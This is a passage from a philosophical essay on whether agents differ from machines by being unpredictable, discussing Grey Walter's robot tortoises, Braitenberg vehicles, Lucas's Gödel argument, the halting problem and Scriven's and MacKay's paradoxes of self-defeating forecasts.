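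Walter is more cautious in his operating notes from about 1960, where he adds that the exact angle of the scanner can also affect where the tortoise goes. The photograph of the experiment is harder for him to explain. It shows Elsie visiting the left candle and then crossing to the right one, but Holland finds the second half of the crossing mysterious because no light seems to be in the right place to cause it. This unexplained movement is arguably better evidence of unpredictability than the part Walter could explain.

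The same notes describe the tortoise as "quite simple and deterministic mechanically". Walter concluded from the two lights that choice requires no mysterious power, only an ability to change one's point of view. He was playing down free will at least as much as he was promoting his machine. He later suggested to the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland that purely random scanning might be more lifelike than the tortoise's "rather monotonous" rotation. This would have built chance into the mechanism, which the original design did not do.

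### Easier to build than to work out

Walter had also noticed how little an observer can learn from watching. He imagined a creature with two brain cells, A and B, each producing its own kind of behaviour. An observer can see whether neither cell is active, one is, or both are active independently. But Walter thought the observer would have to interfere with the creature to find out whether A is driving B, B is driving A, or each is driving the other.

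Valentino Braitenberg, an Italian neuroanatomist and cyberneticist, developed a similar idea in his 1984 book *Vehicles*. He did not list Walter's *The Living Brain* among his references, which the book's reviewer in Bactra Review found odd. Braitenberg's vehicles are imaginary. A simple one has a light sensor at each front corner and a separately driven wheel on each side at the back, and the only design choice is how to wire the sensors to the wheels.

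In the vehicle that Braitenberg called a coward, one wire runs from the left sensor to the left wheel and another from the right sensor to the right wheel. More light makes a wheel turn faster. Suppose each wheel's speed in centimetres per second equals its sensor's reading, and a lamp ahead and to the left produces readings of 5 on the left and 3 on the right. The vehicle then moves forward at 4 cm per second and turns right, away from the lamp. If its wheels are 10 cm apart, it turns by (5 − 3)/10 = 0.2 radians, or about 11°, every second. It slows down in dimmer surroundings.

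In another vehicle, the two wires cross, so the left sensor's 5 goes to the right wheel and the right sensor's 3 goes to the left wheel. The vehicle turns left towards the lamp at 11° per second and speeds up as the light grows stronger, until it hits the lamp. Braitenberg called this vehicle aggressive.

A third vehicle also turns towards the lamp, but its wires are uncrossed and slow the wheels down, so that each wheel runs at 8 minus its sensor's reading. With the same lamp, its left wheel runs at 3 and its right wheel at 5, just like the aggressive vehicle's, so an observer can't tell from the turn alone whether a vehicle's wires cross. The two differ only as the light gets stronger. At readings of 7 and 6, the aggressive vehicle has sped up to 6.5 cm per second and the other has slowed to 1.5. Braitenberg's lesson was that inventing a machine is easier than analysing one. Building any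 of these vehicles takes two wires, but identifying one from its behaviour takes several well-chosen observations and a list of the possibilities.

Holland had the circuit diagram, the notes and a photograph of Elsie, one of Grey Walter's tortoises, circling a lamp. In the caption, Walter described the circling as a search for the best level of light. Holland still could not tell whether the bright-light rule had been triggered at all, or whether Elsie had kept losing sight of the lamp and finding it again.

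### The ant, the beach and the footstool

An observer can also mistakenly look inside an agent for the cause of behavior that comes from its surroundings. *Cognitive Perspectives on Robot Behavior* (Billing, 2010) retells a parable about an ant crossing a beach, from a 1969 book by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. The ant's track twists so much that someone who saw only the track might credit the ant with complicated navigation. But a simple control system on a complicated surface could also produce that track. On a sheet of glass, the same ant might walk nearly straight.

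The parable shows that a winding path is poor evidence of a complicated ant, but it doesn't show that ants are simple. Desert ants can return almost directly to the nest after a long, winding search for food, which requires some running record of direction and distance. The straight return is therefore better evidence of what is inside the ant than the winding search is.

In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks and his group at MIT built robots on a similar principle, without a central plan or a detailed internal model of the world. One of the first, Allen, measured distances by sonar, and a separate computer ran its three layers of control. The lowest layer treated every nearby object as a repelling force. With this layer alone, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until somebody approached and then move away. A second layer gave it a new random heading about every ten seconds. A third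 looked for distant places and steered towards them while the lowest layer kept dodging obstacles, so no layer contained the route Allen took.

Boden notes in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises* that Walter analysed his machines in an equivalent way around 1961. He explained how a machine got past an obstacle to reach a light in terms of four reflexes, some of which took priority over others.

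### From a known response to an unknown path

A forecaster who knows Walter's four rules perfectly needs little more than a tortoise's current sensor readings to predict what it will do in the next second. The tortoise's circuit also keeps a brief trace of the last obstacle or flash of light, a small case of the hidden state that defeated Ashby's students.

To predict a tortoise's next minute, a forecaster also needs to know the room, since every movement changes what the sensors register next. A photograph Holland discusses shows Elsie on the way to a distant candle. Walter had fixed another candle to the shell so that a long exposure would record the path. Elsie came to a polished fire-screen, chased the reflection of its own candle for some time, and only then found the distant candle. A forecaster who left out the candle on the shell would have got the path wrong. The forecaster's map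 of the room would also go out of date, because the tortoises pushed light obstacles aside and sometimes left them neatly against the wall.

Even an excellent map contains small errors, and collisions can enlarge them. If a forecast of a robot's position is off by 1 mm and each collision doubles the error, the forecast will be off by just over a metre after ten collisions.

Doubling is an assumption, but a modest one for round obstacles. Imagine a round robot that rebounds like a billiard ball from a table leg, where the radii of the robot and the leg add up to R. If it is off-centre by a small distance d in a nearly head-on collision, it leaves at an angle of about 2d/R from the expected direction. After travelling a distance L, its error has grown to about

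d × (1 + 2L/R).

With R = 20 cm and L = 1 m, the error grows elevenfold. An error of one millimetre becomes 11 mm after one such collision and 12 cm after two, and after the third the robot heads in a quite different direction from the one forecast. A flat wall would not enlarge this kind of error, so how quickly a forecast fails depends on the obstacles as well as the robot.

A tortoise's path is harder to predict around other machines or people, because they react too. When Elmer and Elsie met, each switched off its headlamp on seeing the other's light, removing what had attracted the other, so neither path could be predicted separately. At a meeting of the British Association, a tortoise kept approaching women's legs. Boden presumes this was because their nylon stockings reflected the light. Predicting its path would have required predicting where the women would stand and whether they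 would step back. A robot among people can be as hard to predict as the people are, even if its mechanism is simple and fully known.

### What remains predictable

Sabbatini (1999) writes in *Imitation of Life* that the tortoises never repeated a behaviour exactly but followed a general pattern. Two of the surviving photographs show the tortoise Elsie entering its hutch, once after starting on the right and once after starting on the left. The paths look quite different, partly because the eye always turns the same way.

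This happens because homing on a light reduces errors. Each time the tortoise loses the light, its eye scans until it finds the light again, and the tortoise usually ends up on a better heading. If every scan halved the error, seven scans would reduce the 1,024 mm error from ten collisions to 8 mm. Sensitivity to its surroundings makes the tortoise's route hard to forecast, but it can also make the destination easy to forecast.

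The tortoises did not reliably reach their hutch, though. Walter designed them to return there and recharge when their batteries ran low. Holland found no record that the full cycle ever worked with complete success, although several popular accounts describe it. Walter admitted that most of the tortoises, if left alone, would run out of power on the way. After the lamp set fire to the original hutch, nobody fitted a charger to the replacement.

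Other predictions depend less on success. A robot that moves at 10 cm per second cannot be more than 6 m from its starting point after a minute, and it will not pass through a wall. Its average behaviour may also be regular. If a wandering robot makes 100 moves of 10 cm, each in a random direction across an open floor, nobody can say where it will finish, but over many trials its typical distance from the start will be 10 × √100 cm, or one metre. Forecasts don't always get worse as they reach further ahead. An observer might know what a tortoise will do in the next second and that it will probably be near the lamp in half an hour, but have no idea where it will be in two minutes.

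### Learning and richer senses

Walter's next machine could learn to link two stimuli that repeatedly occurred together, such as a whistle and a light. After about 10 to 20 pairings, IEEE Spectrum reports, a tortoise would approach the sound without any light, but it lost the habit if the whistle kept coming alone. Two tortoises with the same wiring could then respond differently to the same whistle, so anyone predicting their behavior would also need to know how each had been trained.

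More sensors cause a different problem, because a table of the robot's responses becomes too long to read. Billing describes a simple robot with eight proximity sensors. If each can register ten levels, there are 10^8 possible combinations, and reading the table at one entry per second would take more than three years. A camera with 100 × 100 pixels and 256 shades of grey can register about 10^24,082 different images, far too many for anyone to write out in a table.

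Engineers can instead train a neural network on examples, and it will then respond to any image, including the vast majority that nobody has considered. Edmonds (2022) warns in *Two aspects of AI* that such an algorithm may work well on its training data and much less well on similar data from another context. A forecaster at least knew every response a tortoise could make, but she may not know what a trained robot will do in the next second if the scene is new. Engineers with a copy of the network can often compute its response to a given image, but they need the image first, and that depends on where the robot has gone and what the people around it have done.

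Learning can also make behavior easier to predict. In Edmonds's example, a horse and rider who train together become more predictable to each other, though the horse never becomes a set of well-defined signals. A robot that adapts to a household might likewise surprise a visitor more than it surprises the family.

### Complex behaviour and simple parts

These machines make it hard to infer a complex mind from complex behaviour. Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics* quotes Walter's remark that if an animal behaved as the tortoise did in front of a mirror, observers might accept it as evidence of some self-awareness. The behaviour was caused by a small lamp, which Walter had originally fitted only to show when the steering motor was running. When the tortoise faced a mirror, its light sensor detected the lamp's reflection, which stopped the steering and turned the lamp off.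 The reflection then disappeared, so the steering and the lamp came on again.

A robot's behaviour cannot always show whether it plans. Billing explains that engineers can, in principle, compute every plan in advance and store the results as reactive rules. The robot would then act like a planner without planning. In practice, purely reactive robots that carry out long sequences of steps have proved very difficult to build, so success at such a task is some evidence of memory or planning. Changing the circumstances gives better evidence. Disconnecting the lamp should end the mirror dance, and a polished fire-screen may delay a tortoise, while a robot with a good map would drive straight past the screen.

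It is also unsafe to infer that something lacks agency because its parts are simple. People are agents, even though a single nerve cell is not. Edmonds argues that even an entity that is fairly simple as a whole can have goals at odds with ours, because the complexity may lie in the process that produced it. His examples include viruses, which evolution has shaped to thrive at our expense. Whether a virus really has goals is debatable, but the number of parts it has doesn't settle the question.

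A tortoise kept correcting its course towards moderate light despite collisions and detours, which is at least like having a goal. But it could represent very little of the world, because it had only the present signal from its eye and a trace of the last obstacle that faded in about a second. That limit is a better reason to doubt its agency than its small number of vacuum tubes, which doesn't settle the question. The limit also has nothing to do with how well anyone could predict the tortoise's path. Edmonds's example of horses also separates agency from predictability. A frustrated horse may defy its rider in ways that are easy to foresee, while a willing but badly trained one may misunderstand and do something nobody expected.

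## Lucas's machine that gets a mind of its own

Each of Walter's tortoises had only two vacuum tubes. Someone who thinks agents differ in kind from machines could reply that we shouldn't expect a machine with so few parts to be an agent, but that a machine with millions might be one. Turing raised a similar possibility near the end of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, when he returned to Lovelace's remark that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do.

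Turing suggested that a person can put an idea into a machine, and that the machine will respond for a while and then fall quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He also compared this to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor, that is below its critical size. A neutron entering from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a few are supercritical and can turn a single idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too.

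Some arithmetic shows how sharp the threshold is. Let k be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If k is less than 1, one neutron from outside leads on average to

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

neutrons in all. That is 10 if k is 0.9, and 100 if k is 0.99. But if k is 1.01, the thousandth generation alone contains about 21,000 neutrons on average, and the numbers keep rising.

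A pile can therefore behave very differently from one that is slightly smaller, but each neutron obeys the same laws in both, and engineers can calculate the critical size before they build anything. Turing's comparison is about how readily a mind produces new ideas, and a mind that produces many may still have ideas that its friends can predict.

### "Within the meaning of the act"

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas turned the comparison into a point about prediction. He agreed that complexity often brings differences in kind. He thought it conceivable, if implausible, that a sufficiently complex machine would no longer be "predictable, even in principle", and would begin to act independently. It might then have "a mind of its own", a phrase he found very revealing. The BBC had already used the same phrase about the tortoises.

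Lucas required that we recognise the new behaviour as intelligent, which rules out mistakes and random shots, and that we did not program it in. He said a machine whose behaviour met both conditions would "cease to be a machine, within the meaning of the act". The phrase comes from British law, where an Act of Parliament often gives an ordinary word a special sense. In Lucas's sense, a machine is something whose overall operation we can understand from the operations of its parts. Each part either does what the machine's construction and initial state determine, or chooses at random from a definite number of definite operations.

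Lucas allows machines to make random choices, so unpredictability alone does not stop something from being a machine. He imagined a device that makes its choices by counting how many radium atoms have disintegrated in a container during the past half-minute. If radioactive decay is random, nobody can predict what the device will do next, but we can list in advance everything it might do. Lucas wrote that with the machine that had acquired a mind, we "could not even tell the limits of what it could do". He was already distinguishing things by whether we can list what they might do.

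### What counts as programmed in

Suppose a chess program sacrifices its queen and wins, in a position its programmers never considered. In one sense they did not program the sacrifice in, because no line of the program mentions it. By that standard, Turing's machine for finding the ten-thousandth prime also does something nobody programmed in, and so do trained systems that surprise their makers. But every move of the chess program still follows from the workings of its parts, so Lucas must have meant the stronger condition that the behaviour does not follow from the program and inputs at all. A working digital computer never meets that condition, however well it plays.

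Lucas's demand for behaviour that is intelligent but not random is easier to defend. In *The Gödelian Argument*, the text of a 1996 talk, Lucas (2003) gave the examples of Titian, Bach and Shakespeare. Each developed a style that we can learn to recognise. A second-rate artist would have been content to keep producing variations on that style, but these artists broke out of it. Nothing in their earlier work required the new step, but afterwards people could see that it was right. Lucas concluded that an act can be reasonable without following a rule set beforehand.

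This is close to Stokhof's proposal that a surprising act should make sense to others once it has happened. It does not require the act to be unpredictable in principle. A listener could find a new turn in Bach's music exactly right even if someone with a complete description of Bach's brain could have predicted it.

### A discovery or a definition?

Lucas believed that mathematics had shown that minds are not machines in his sense. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of formal rules strong enough for simple arithmetic has a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is unprovable in the system". If the system could prove the sentence, the sentence would be false and the system would contradict itself, so the sentence is unprovable and therefore true. Lucas argued that a machine working by those rules cannot prove this sentence, while a person who follows Gödel's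 reasoning can see that it is true. Adding the sentence to the machine only creates a different machine with an unprovable sentence of its own. In the main reply, the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that the reasoning shows only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the person also has to know that the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. In a 1990 retrospect on *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas answered that anyone who offers a machine as a model of the mind must vouch for its consistency, because an inconsistent machine would affirm anything, even that 0 = 1, and people are more selective. But a person could be a consistent machine without anyone knowing which machine she is or being able to vouch for its consistency,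 and then nobody would have the premise that Lucas's argument needs.

Without the Gödel argument, Lucas's claim about the complex machine must be judged on its own. Lucas acknowledged that his thesis was becoming "more a matter of conceptual analysis" than of mathematical discovery. He had defined machines as things that work in a certain way, so anything that stops working that way stops being a machine. Under this definition, nobody can refute the claim that machines are predictable in principle, or that they have only possibilities we can list, because any counterexample would not count as a machine.

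The definition does have the useful consequence that a thing's origin doesn't matter. Lucas said that there would be two ways of bringing new minds into the world, by begetting children and by constructing very complicated systems of valves and relays. In the 1996 talk he reminded his critics that he had allowed from the start that something made of silicon could have a mind of its own. The everyday argument ended in a choice between saying that complex machines become agents and saying that predictability was the wrong way to tell agents from machines. Lucas in effect chose the first option, but then stopped calling such things machines. He gave no evidence that complexity could turn a machine into an agent.

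There is reason to doubt that a machine could become unpredictable just by growing more complex. Suppose that a hundred relays each open or close by a fixed rule that depends only on the relays wired to them. The pattern of open and closed relays at one moment then fixes the pattern at the next. This remains true if we add another relay with a fixed rule, or a billion more. For the behaviour of the whole to stop following from the parts, some relay inside the large machine would have to stop following the rule it followed on the workbench. Philosophers call this strong emergence. If anyone observed it in relays, physicists would be at least as surprised as philosophers.

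### No program can forecast every program

A system can be unpredictable even when all its parts follow fixed rules and the observer is careful and unhurried. This result goes back to a paper Turing published in 1936, and a short proof follows.

1. Suppose that somebody has written a forecasting program, F. It takes the text of any program together with any input, and always outputs the correct answer to the question of whether that program, run on that input, will ever stop.
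2. Write another program, D, which takes the text of a program and uses F to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If F's output is "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If F's output is "never stops", D stops.
3. Now run D on its own text. If F's output is "stops", D never stops. If F's output is "never stops", D stops. F is wrong either way.
4. So nobody can write F.

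The question of whether a program will ever stop is therefore *undecidable*, meaning no single method gives the right answer in every case. Program D works much like a person who hears a prediction of what she will do and then does the opposite.

The word "ever" is essential to the proof. A forecaster can find out whether a program will stop within a million steps by running a copy for that many steps. The same method works for any other question with a deadline, as long as the forecaster has the program, its input and enough time. Most questions people ask about one another have deadlines, such as whether a friend will come to dinner on Thursday, and no theorem about unlimited time makes those questions undecidable.

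### Azadi's argument

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, tries to show that every autonomous agent is unpredictable in this way. He first defines autonomy by three properties. The agent has internal states that its present inputs do not wholly fix, it generates actions from its own internal logic, and it can both read from its environment and write to it. He then reasons in steps:

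1. If an agent with these properties can pursue arbitrary goals, somebody could give it the goal of imitating a universal computer. Its internal states would stand for the computer's states, and the environment would serve as the computer's memory.
2. The question of whether the agent will ever reach its goal is then the same as the question of whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.
3. No general method can answer that question, so no general method can predict whether the agent will succeed.

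Azadi concludes that unpredictability is "constitutive of what it means to be a truly autonomous agent".

This argument depends mostly on the phrase "arbitrary goals", which is not among the three properties. A tortoise arguably had all three, in a small way. Its circuit kept a trace of the last obstacle, its movements came from that circuit, and it pushed light objects about. But nobody could have given it the goal of imitating a computer. Nobody could give a wasp that goal either, yet many people would call a wasp an agent.

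A clerk with pencil and paper can imitate a computer by looking up each step of a program in a table of rules and writing down the result. Nobody has a general method for telling whether such a clerk will ever finish, but anyone with the table can say exactly what he will write next. The undecidability comes from the program, and it applies to the clerk only while he follows the table. If he gets bored and goes for a walk, he seems to show more autonomy, but the proof of undecidability no longer applies to him.

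### A row of cells

Undecidability also turns up where there are no goals at all. Take an endless row of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1, and change all of them at once by a single rule. A cell contains 1 at the next step if it or its right-hand neighbour contains 1 now, unless the cell and both its neighbours all contain 1, in which case it changes to 0. Starting from a single 1, and leaving out the 0s on either side, the first six rows are

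1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111, 110001.

Mathematicians call this system Rule 110. Matthew Cook proved that it can imitate any computer, given a suitable starting row. It follows that no general method can determine, for every starting row, whether a given pattern will ever appear. The cells have no goals or standard of success.

Azadi could reply that he never meant undecidability to be enough for agency, since he also requires rules well adapted to reaching a goal. That is fair, but then the goal, rather than undecidability, separates an agent from Rule 110. He also denies that AI systems can have genuine agency, however complex they are. Yet an ordinary computer with unlimited memory raises undecidable questions just as a person with unlimited paper does, so he must be relying on some other difference between computers and people.

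### A hundred bits

Real computers and people have limited memory. A closed device with 100 bits of memory, which takes no input and follows fixed rules, has 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible states. After at most that many steps it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself forever. A forecaster with a copy of the device can therefore answer every question about what it will *ever* do by running the copy until it starts to repeat. This makes the device predictable in principle, though it may be unpredictable in practice, because at a billion steps per second the run could take 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

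Azadi uses the same reasoning in one of his own proofs, noting that questions about machines with bounded memory are decidable because somebody can go through all their configurations. He lists the assumption of unbounded resources among the limitations of his framework, and for a theory of agency it is a serious one. The reasoning works for any finite number of bits, not just 100. If a person in a sealed habitat, together with everything in it, could take only finitely many states and followed fixed rules, the reasoning would apply to her too. Giving her an endless supply of paper would not make her an agent.

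Lucas addressed a similar worry in his retrospect on *Minds, Machines and Gödel*. The philosopher David Boyer had observed that after a person's death a machine could reproduce everything she had ever said and done, since it was all finite. Lucas answered that the real issue is whether a machine could copy a living person, who can still do many different things. He was right that replaying a record is different from predicting. But a device with 100 bits can also do many different things, depending on its starting state, and we can calculate all of them, so having unused possibilities does not make a thing unpredictable in principle.

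### When there is no short cut

Azadi's title refers to computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if nobody can find its outcome faster than by running it step by step. The small generator that multiplied by 21 and added 17 was not irreducible. Ten steps always add 70 to its hidden number, dropping any hundreds, so a hundred steps bring it back to where it started. Anyone who has noticed this knows, without running any steps, that a generator started at 07 will be at 07 again after a million steps.

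Azadi argues that undecidability implies irreducibility, at least from some starting points. This seems to be a mistake. Suppose a universal computer is changed so that it counts to 2 after its first step, to 4 after its second, to 8 after its third, and so on. Whether it will ever stop is as undecidable as before, but it now spends nearly all its time counting, which a forecaster can skip. To find its state after a billion ticks, she needs to work through only about 30 steps of the original computation.

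Irreducibility also does not always prevent prediction, because a forecaster with a faster copy of the system can finish first even where there is no short cut. If somebody built Rule 110 out of relays that took a minute to produce each row, a laptop could print the thousandth row before the relays had produced the second. An irreducible system would be unpredictable to everyone only if nobody could build anything that ran the same steps faster, and that depends on the available hardware, not on whether the system has goals.

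### Things that make themselves

When Azadi denies that computers can be agents, he cites Johannes Jaeger of the University of Vienna. But Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, does not base agency on irreducibility. He grants that an algorithm can be irreducible and surprise us because we cannot follow every step. But its instructions and computing environment stay as somebody set them beforehand. An organism, in his view, is complex in a different way, because it keeps producing the conditions that make its own activity possible.

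Jaeger's main example is a free-living cell. Its metabolism makes proteins and the materials for its membrane. The proteins fold into their working shapes only in the cell's regulated interior, and the membrane maintains that interior with the help of proteins that carry substances across it. Without working proteins, the metabolism would stop. Biologists call this self-manufacture *autopoiesis*. Jaeger argues that it gives the cell a goal of its own, which is to stay alive, whereas an algorithm's goals always come from the people who build or use it.

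*Every body's gotta eat* (Nave, 2022), a doctoral thesis in philosophy, illustrates this difference by comparing the control centre of Britain's electricity network with a living cell. The centre keeps the grid at 400 kilovolts, partly by forecasting demand. It relies on the grid for its own power, so it would shut down some time after the grid failed. But its copper wires and silicon transistors would remain intact, and it could start again when the power returned. A cell without a supply of energy and matter falls apart for good, because it has to stay active to keep replacing its parts.

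Both writers also claim that organisms cannot be fully predicted. Jaeger, using terms from the statistician Leonard Savage, says that an algorithm operates in a small world, where a fixed set of variables and rules defines every problem it could meet, while an organism lives in a large world, where it must first work out what the problems are. He says that living beings can behave and evolve in ways "not foreseeable, even in principle". Nave writes that organisms depend on "unprestatable" change in what they can do, so no equation could fix their possible futures in advance.

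The claim is that some possibilities cannot be listed in advance, not just that the list is long. We can list the six faces of a die before anyone throws it. But a naturalist who watched the first feathered dinosaurs and tried to list everything feathers could do might have included warmth and display and left out flight. On this view, trying harder would not have been enough, because some of the categories he needed did not exist yet.

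### What nobody can list

Jaeger supports his claim by saying that the laws of physics do not fully determine how an organism builds and rebuilds itself, which also depends on its history and surroundings. But the laws of motion alone do not determine where Mars will be next year either. An astronomer also needs to know its current position and velocity. A full description of an organism would include every molecule that its history has left in place, and a full description of its surroundings could be added. Even if the laws alone do not determine what the organism does, the laws and these descriptions together might. If chance events among the molecules prevent this, the organism is unpredictable in the way that a lump of radium is.

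Jaeger also makes a concession that weakens his position. He accepts that researchers have produced self-producing patterns in cellular automata, which are systems of cells like Rule 110. Others have written programs that change their own rules. He grants that at first sight there is no reason why a simulation could not fully capture the dynamics of living systems. He cites arguments by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen and others that any such simulation must remain incomplete, but he does not set them out. Without those arguments, it remains possible that a forecaster could run a detailed enough simulation and see new behaviour in it that she had never thought to list.

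Whether we can list a system's possibilities also depends on how we describe it. A person who types 1,000 characters, using 26 letters and a space, can produce about 10^1,431 different texts, and a short program could in principle list them all. But nobody can list everything those texts might do, since one could be a joke about an event that has not happened yet, or a proof in a branch of mathematics that nobody has invented. Both points apply equally to a computer that prints 1,000 characters.

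Self-manufacture is the part of Jaeger's case that does separate a cell from a control centre, and it doesn't depend on unpredictability. He counts even a bacterium as a natural agent, and describes it swimming towards a nutrient. A microbiologist who puts sugar at one end of a dish can predict quite well where the bacteria will gather. People may still doubt that a bacterium is an agent in the fuller sense, because Jaeger says that its internal "models" of the world need not represent anything, but finding out how easy it is to predict would not settle that doubt.

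Jaeger expects that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory. If chemists there assembled a living cell from chemicals, he would presumably call it an agent but not a machine, since he reserves "machine" for systems equivalent to Turing's abstract computer. Lucas similarly refused to call his complicated system of valves and relays a machine. But Lucas would have had to call it one if somebody had learned to predict its behavior from its parts, whereas Jaeger could still call the cell an agent if the chemists knew exactly what it would do next.

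## The person who defies a forecast

A person who learns of a forecast may act against it, whereas bacteria are unaffected by a microbiologist's forecast of where they will gather. Suppose an insurance agent turns down a driver with a terrible record. The driver realises that the agent expects him to have another accident, drives more carefully, and proves the agent wrong. The philosopher Scriven (1965) used this example in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* before arguing for a much stronger claim, that some human choices are impossible to predict however much the forecaster knows.

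### Scriven's argument

If announcing a forecast would make it fail, the forecaster can keep it secret. Scriven wanted to show that in some cases there is no true forecast to keep secret.

His argument is about a person he called *contrapredictive*, for whom proving the forecaster wrong is worth more than the difference between her best and worst options. Suppose a diner values soup at 10 and salad at 7, and gets an extra 5 from ordering something the forecaster did not predict. If the forecaster predicts soup, the soup is worth 10 to her and the salad 12, so she orders salad. If the forecaster predicts salad, the salad is worth 7 and the soup 15, so she orders soup.

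She could also decide by tossing a coin, but the forecaster would still be right half the time by guessing. If she can work out his forecast, she can prove him wrong every time, which gains her 2.5 more on average than the coin would. Scriven's proof concerns this second method.

1. The diner can order any of at least two dishes, chooses rationally, and is contrapredictive.
2. She knows what information the forecaster has, and can work out everything it implies about her order before she has to give it.
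3. Suppose that the information implies that she will order soup, and that she will.
4. Then she works out that he expects soup, and orders something else.
5. This contradicts the supposition, so his information implies either a false forecast or none at all.

More information does not help the forecaster if the person he is predicting has it too. Scriven thought that somebody could still explain her choice exactly afterwards, and that determinism should mean only this. He did not conclude that her choice has no cause.

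Scriven offered a demonstration to answer the possible objection that he had just assumed people can defy a forecast based on complete knowledge. Someone guesses whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns the other way. Each guess has a 1 in 2 chance of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have announced. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, so Scriven has almost certainly defied such an announcement at least once. The demonstration is convincing, but it only shows that people can defy forecasts they hear, and in the proof the diner must work out a forecast that nobody has told her.

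### Who finishes calculating?

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson argued that the proof depends on a hidden assumption about time. The forecaster must have perfect knowledge, make no mistakes, and have enough time to finish his calculation, because a failure caused by his ignorance or slowness would not show that human behaviour is unpredictable. Step 4 also requires the diner to have enough time to finish her calculation. Scriven took for granted that both could have enough time in the same situation.

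But how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. The forecaster has to follow the diner's reasoning, which includes her attempt to copy his calculation, which in turn includes his attempt to follow her reasoning. Suppose, to simplify, that each must work through every step the other takes and then one more. If she has time for 1,000 steps, he needs 1,001, and to copy those she would need 1,002, so they can't both have enough. If he has 1,001 steps and she has 1,000, he finishes, she has to order without knowing his forecast, and it comes true. If he has only 900, he must guess, and she can defy the guess if she manages to copy it.

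Lewis and Richardson used the name "Compatibility Premise" for the assumption that the forecaster and the diner can both finish. They saw no reason to accept it and thought Scriven's conclusion was a good reason to reject it. It is easy to accept by accident because "both can do enough to finish" has two meanings. At an auction, each of two rich bidders may be able to top any particular bid the other makes, but they can't both make the highest bid. Similarly, a fast enough forecaster could predict any given diner, and a fast enough diner could defy any given forecaster, but Scriven needed a diner whom no possible forecaster could predict.

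Working out a forecast and then reversing it does not help the forecaster because, as Lewis and Richardson pointed out, the diner copies whatever forecast he finally settles on. Letting the diner put off ordering until she has finished calculating does not help Scriven either, because the forecaster could take as long as he needed too. If either of them ever finished, the other could eventually finish, and the Compatibility Premise would be true after all. If the premise is false, they both go on calculating forever and she never orders.

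Scriven's possible answer was that once the forecaster's information includes the fact that the diner is contrapredictive, it implies no particular order, so she has nothing to copy. But he confused what the forecaster can work out with what the information implies. If everything in the restaurant follows fixed laws, a complete description of the forecaster, the diner and their surroundings does imply what she will order, even if the forecaster can't work it out in time. An onlooker with this description and a faster computer could predict her order, as long as she did not learn the onlooker's forecast.

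She might try to defy the onlooker as well. Scriven admitted that the number of forecasters she can prove wrong is at most one less than the number of options she has. If the menu has only soup and salad, and the forecaster predicts soup while the onlooker predicts salad, one of them will be right.

The diner is therefore predictable in principle, though she may not be in practice. Scriven sensibly advised that a general who secretly learns how to predict an enemy like her should wait to use this knowledge until the gain is very large, because using it warns the enemy to change.

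### Porridge or prunes

In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, the British physicist and brain scientist Donald MacKay imagined an observer who knows the complete state of your brain just before you choose between porridge and prunes. If the observer shows you a forecast of your choice, reading it changes your brain, which is then no longer in the state he based the forecast on. If he tries to allow for this change, he must also allow for the effect of allowing for it, and so on without end. MacKay credited the basic point to a 1950 paper by the philosopher Karl Popper.

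A sneeze that is far enough along is different, because you can read a prediction that you will sneeze and still be unable to stop. MacKay used this difference to separate voluntary from involuntary actions. He accepted that if the brain is deterministic, an observer who kept the predictions secret could predict both kinds of action.

MacKay later put the point in terms of belief. *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (MacKay, 1970) defines "unconditional assent" as assent that we are logically committed to, whether we like it or not, once we accept the theory and data behind a claim. Anyone who accepts an astronomer's theory and measurements is committed in this way to the predicted date of the next eclipse. You are not committed in this way to a forecast that you will choose porridge. You may accept the forecast and make it come true, but you would not be mistaken to reject it and eat prunes.

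This seems right as a description of your position while you are choosing. But MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, had gone further and denied that such a description of your brain is true at all, arguing that nobody could be wrong to believe a truth. A surprise party is a counterexample. Ruth's friends are right to believe that there is a party she doesn't know about. If Ruth came to believe this, she would be wrong, because she would then know about the party. Yet it is true before anyone tells her, and her ignorance isn't a free choice.

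The observer could write "prunes" on paper and seal it in an envelope. If you open it after eating your prunes, you will agree that he was right before breakfast, although you could not have relied on his forecast while you were making up your mind. The envelope is also a problem for Takács, who concludes from the paradox that no omniscient predictor can exist and that scientific determinism contradicts itself. The paradox requires the forecast to be available to the person it is about, which determinism does not.

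### Announcements that come true

Even an announced forecast can sometimes be correct. MacKay noted that if a scientist tells you how fast you are breathing, the excitement may change the rate, but the scientist can allow for that and give you a figure that will be right once you have read it. No such adjustment is possible for the contrary diner, because she has two dishes to choose from and orders whichever one the forecast doesn't name.

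An election is more like breathing, because the result can shift by small amounts. Suppose that if pollsters announce that a candidate will get a share x of the vote, some of her supporters relax and stay at home, and she actually gets

0.6 − 0.2x.

If they announce 0.6, she gets 0.48, and if they announce 0.48, she gets 0.504. Both forecasts are wrong. To find one that comes true, the pollsters need the announcement and the result to be equal:

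x = 0.6 − 0.2x, so 1.2x = 0.6 and x = 0.5.

If they announce 0.5, she gets 0.5.

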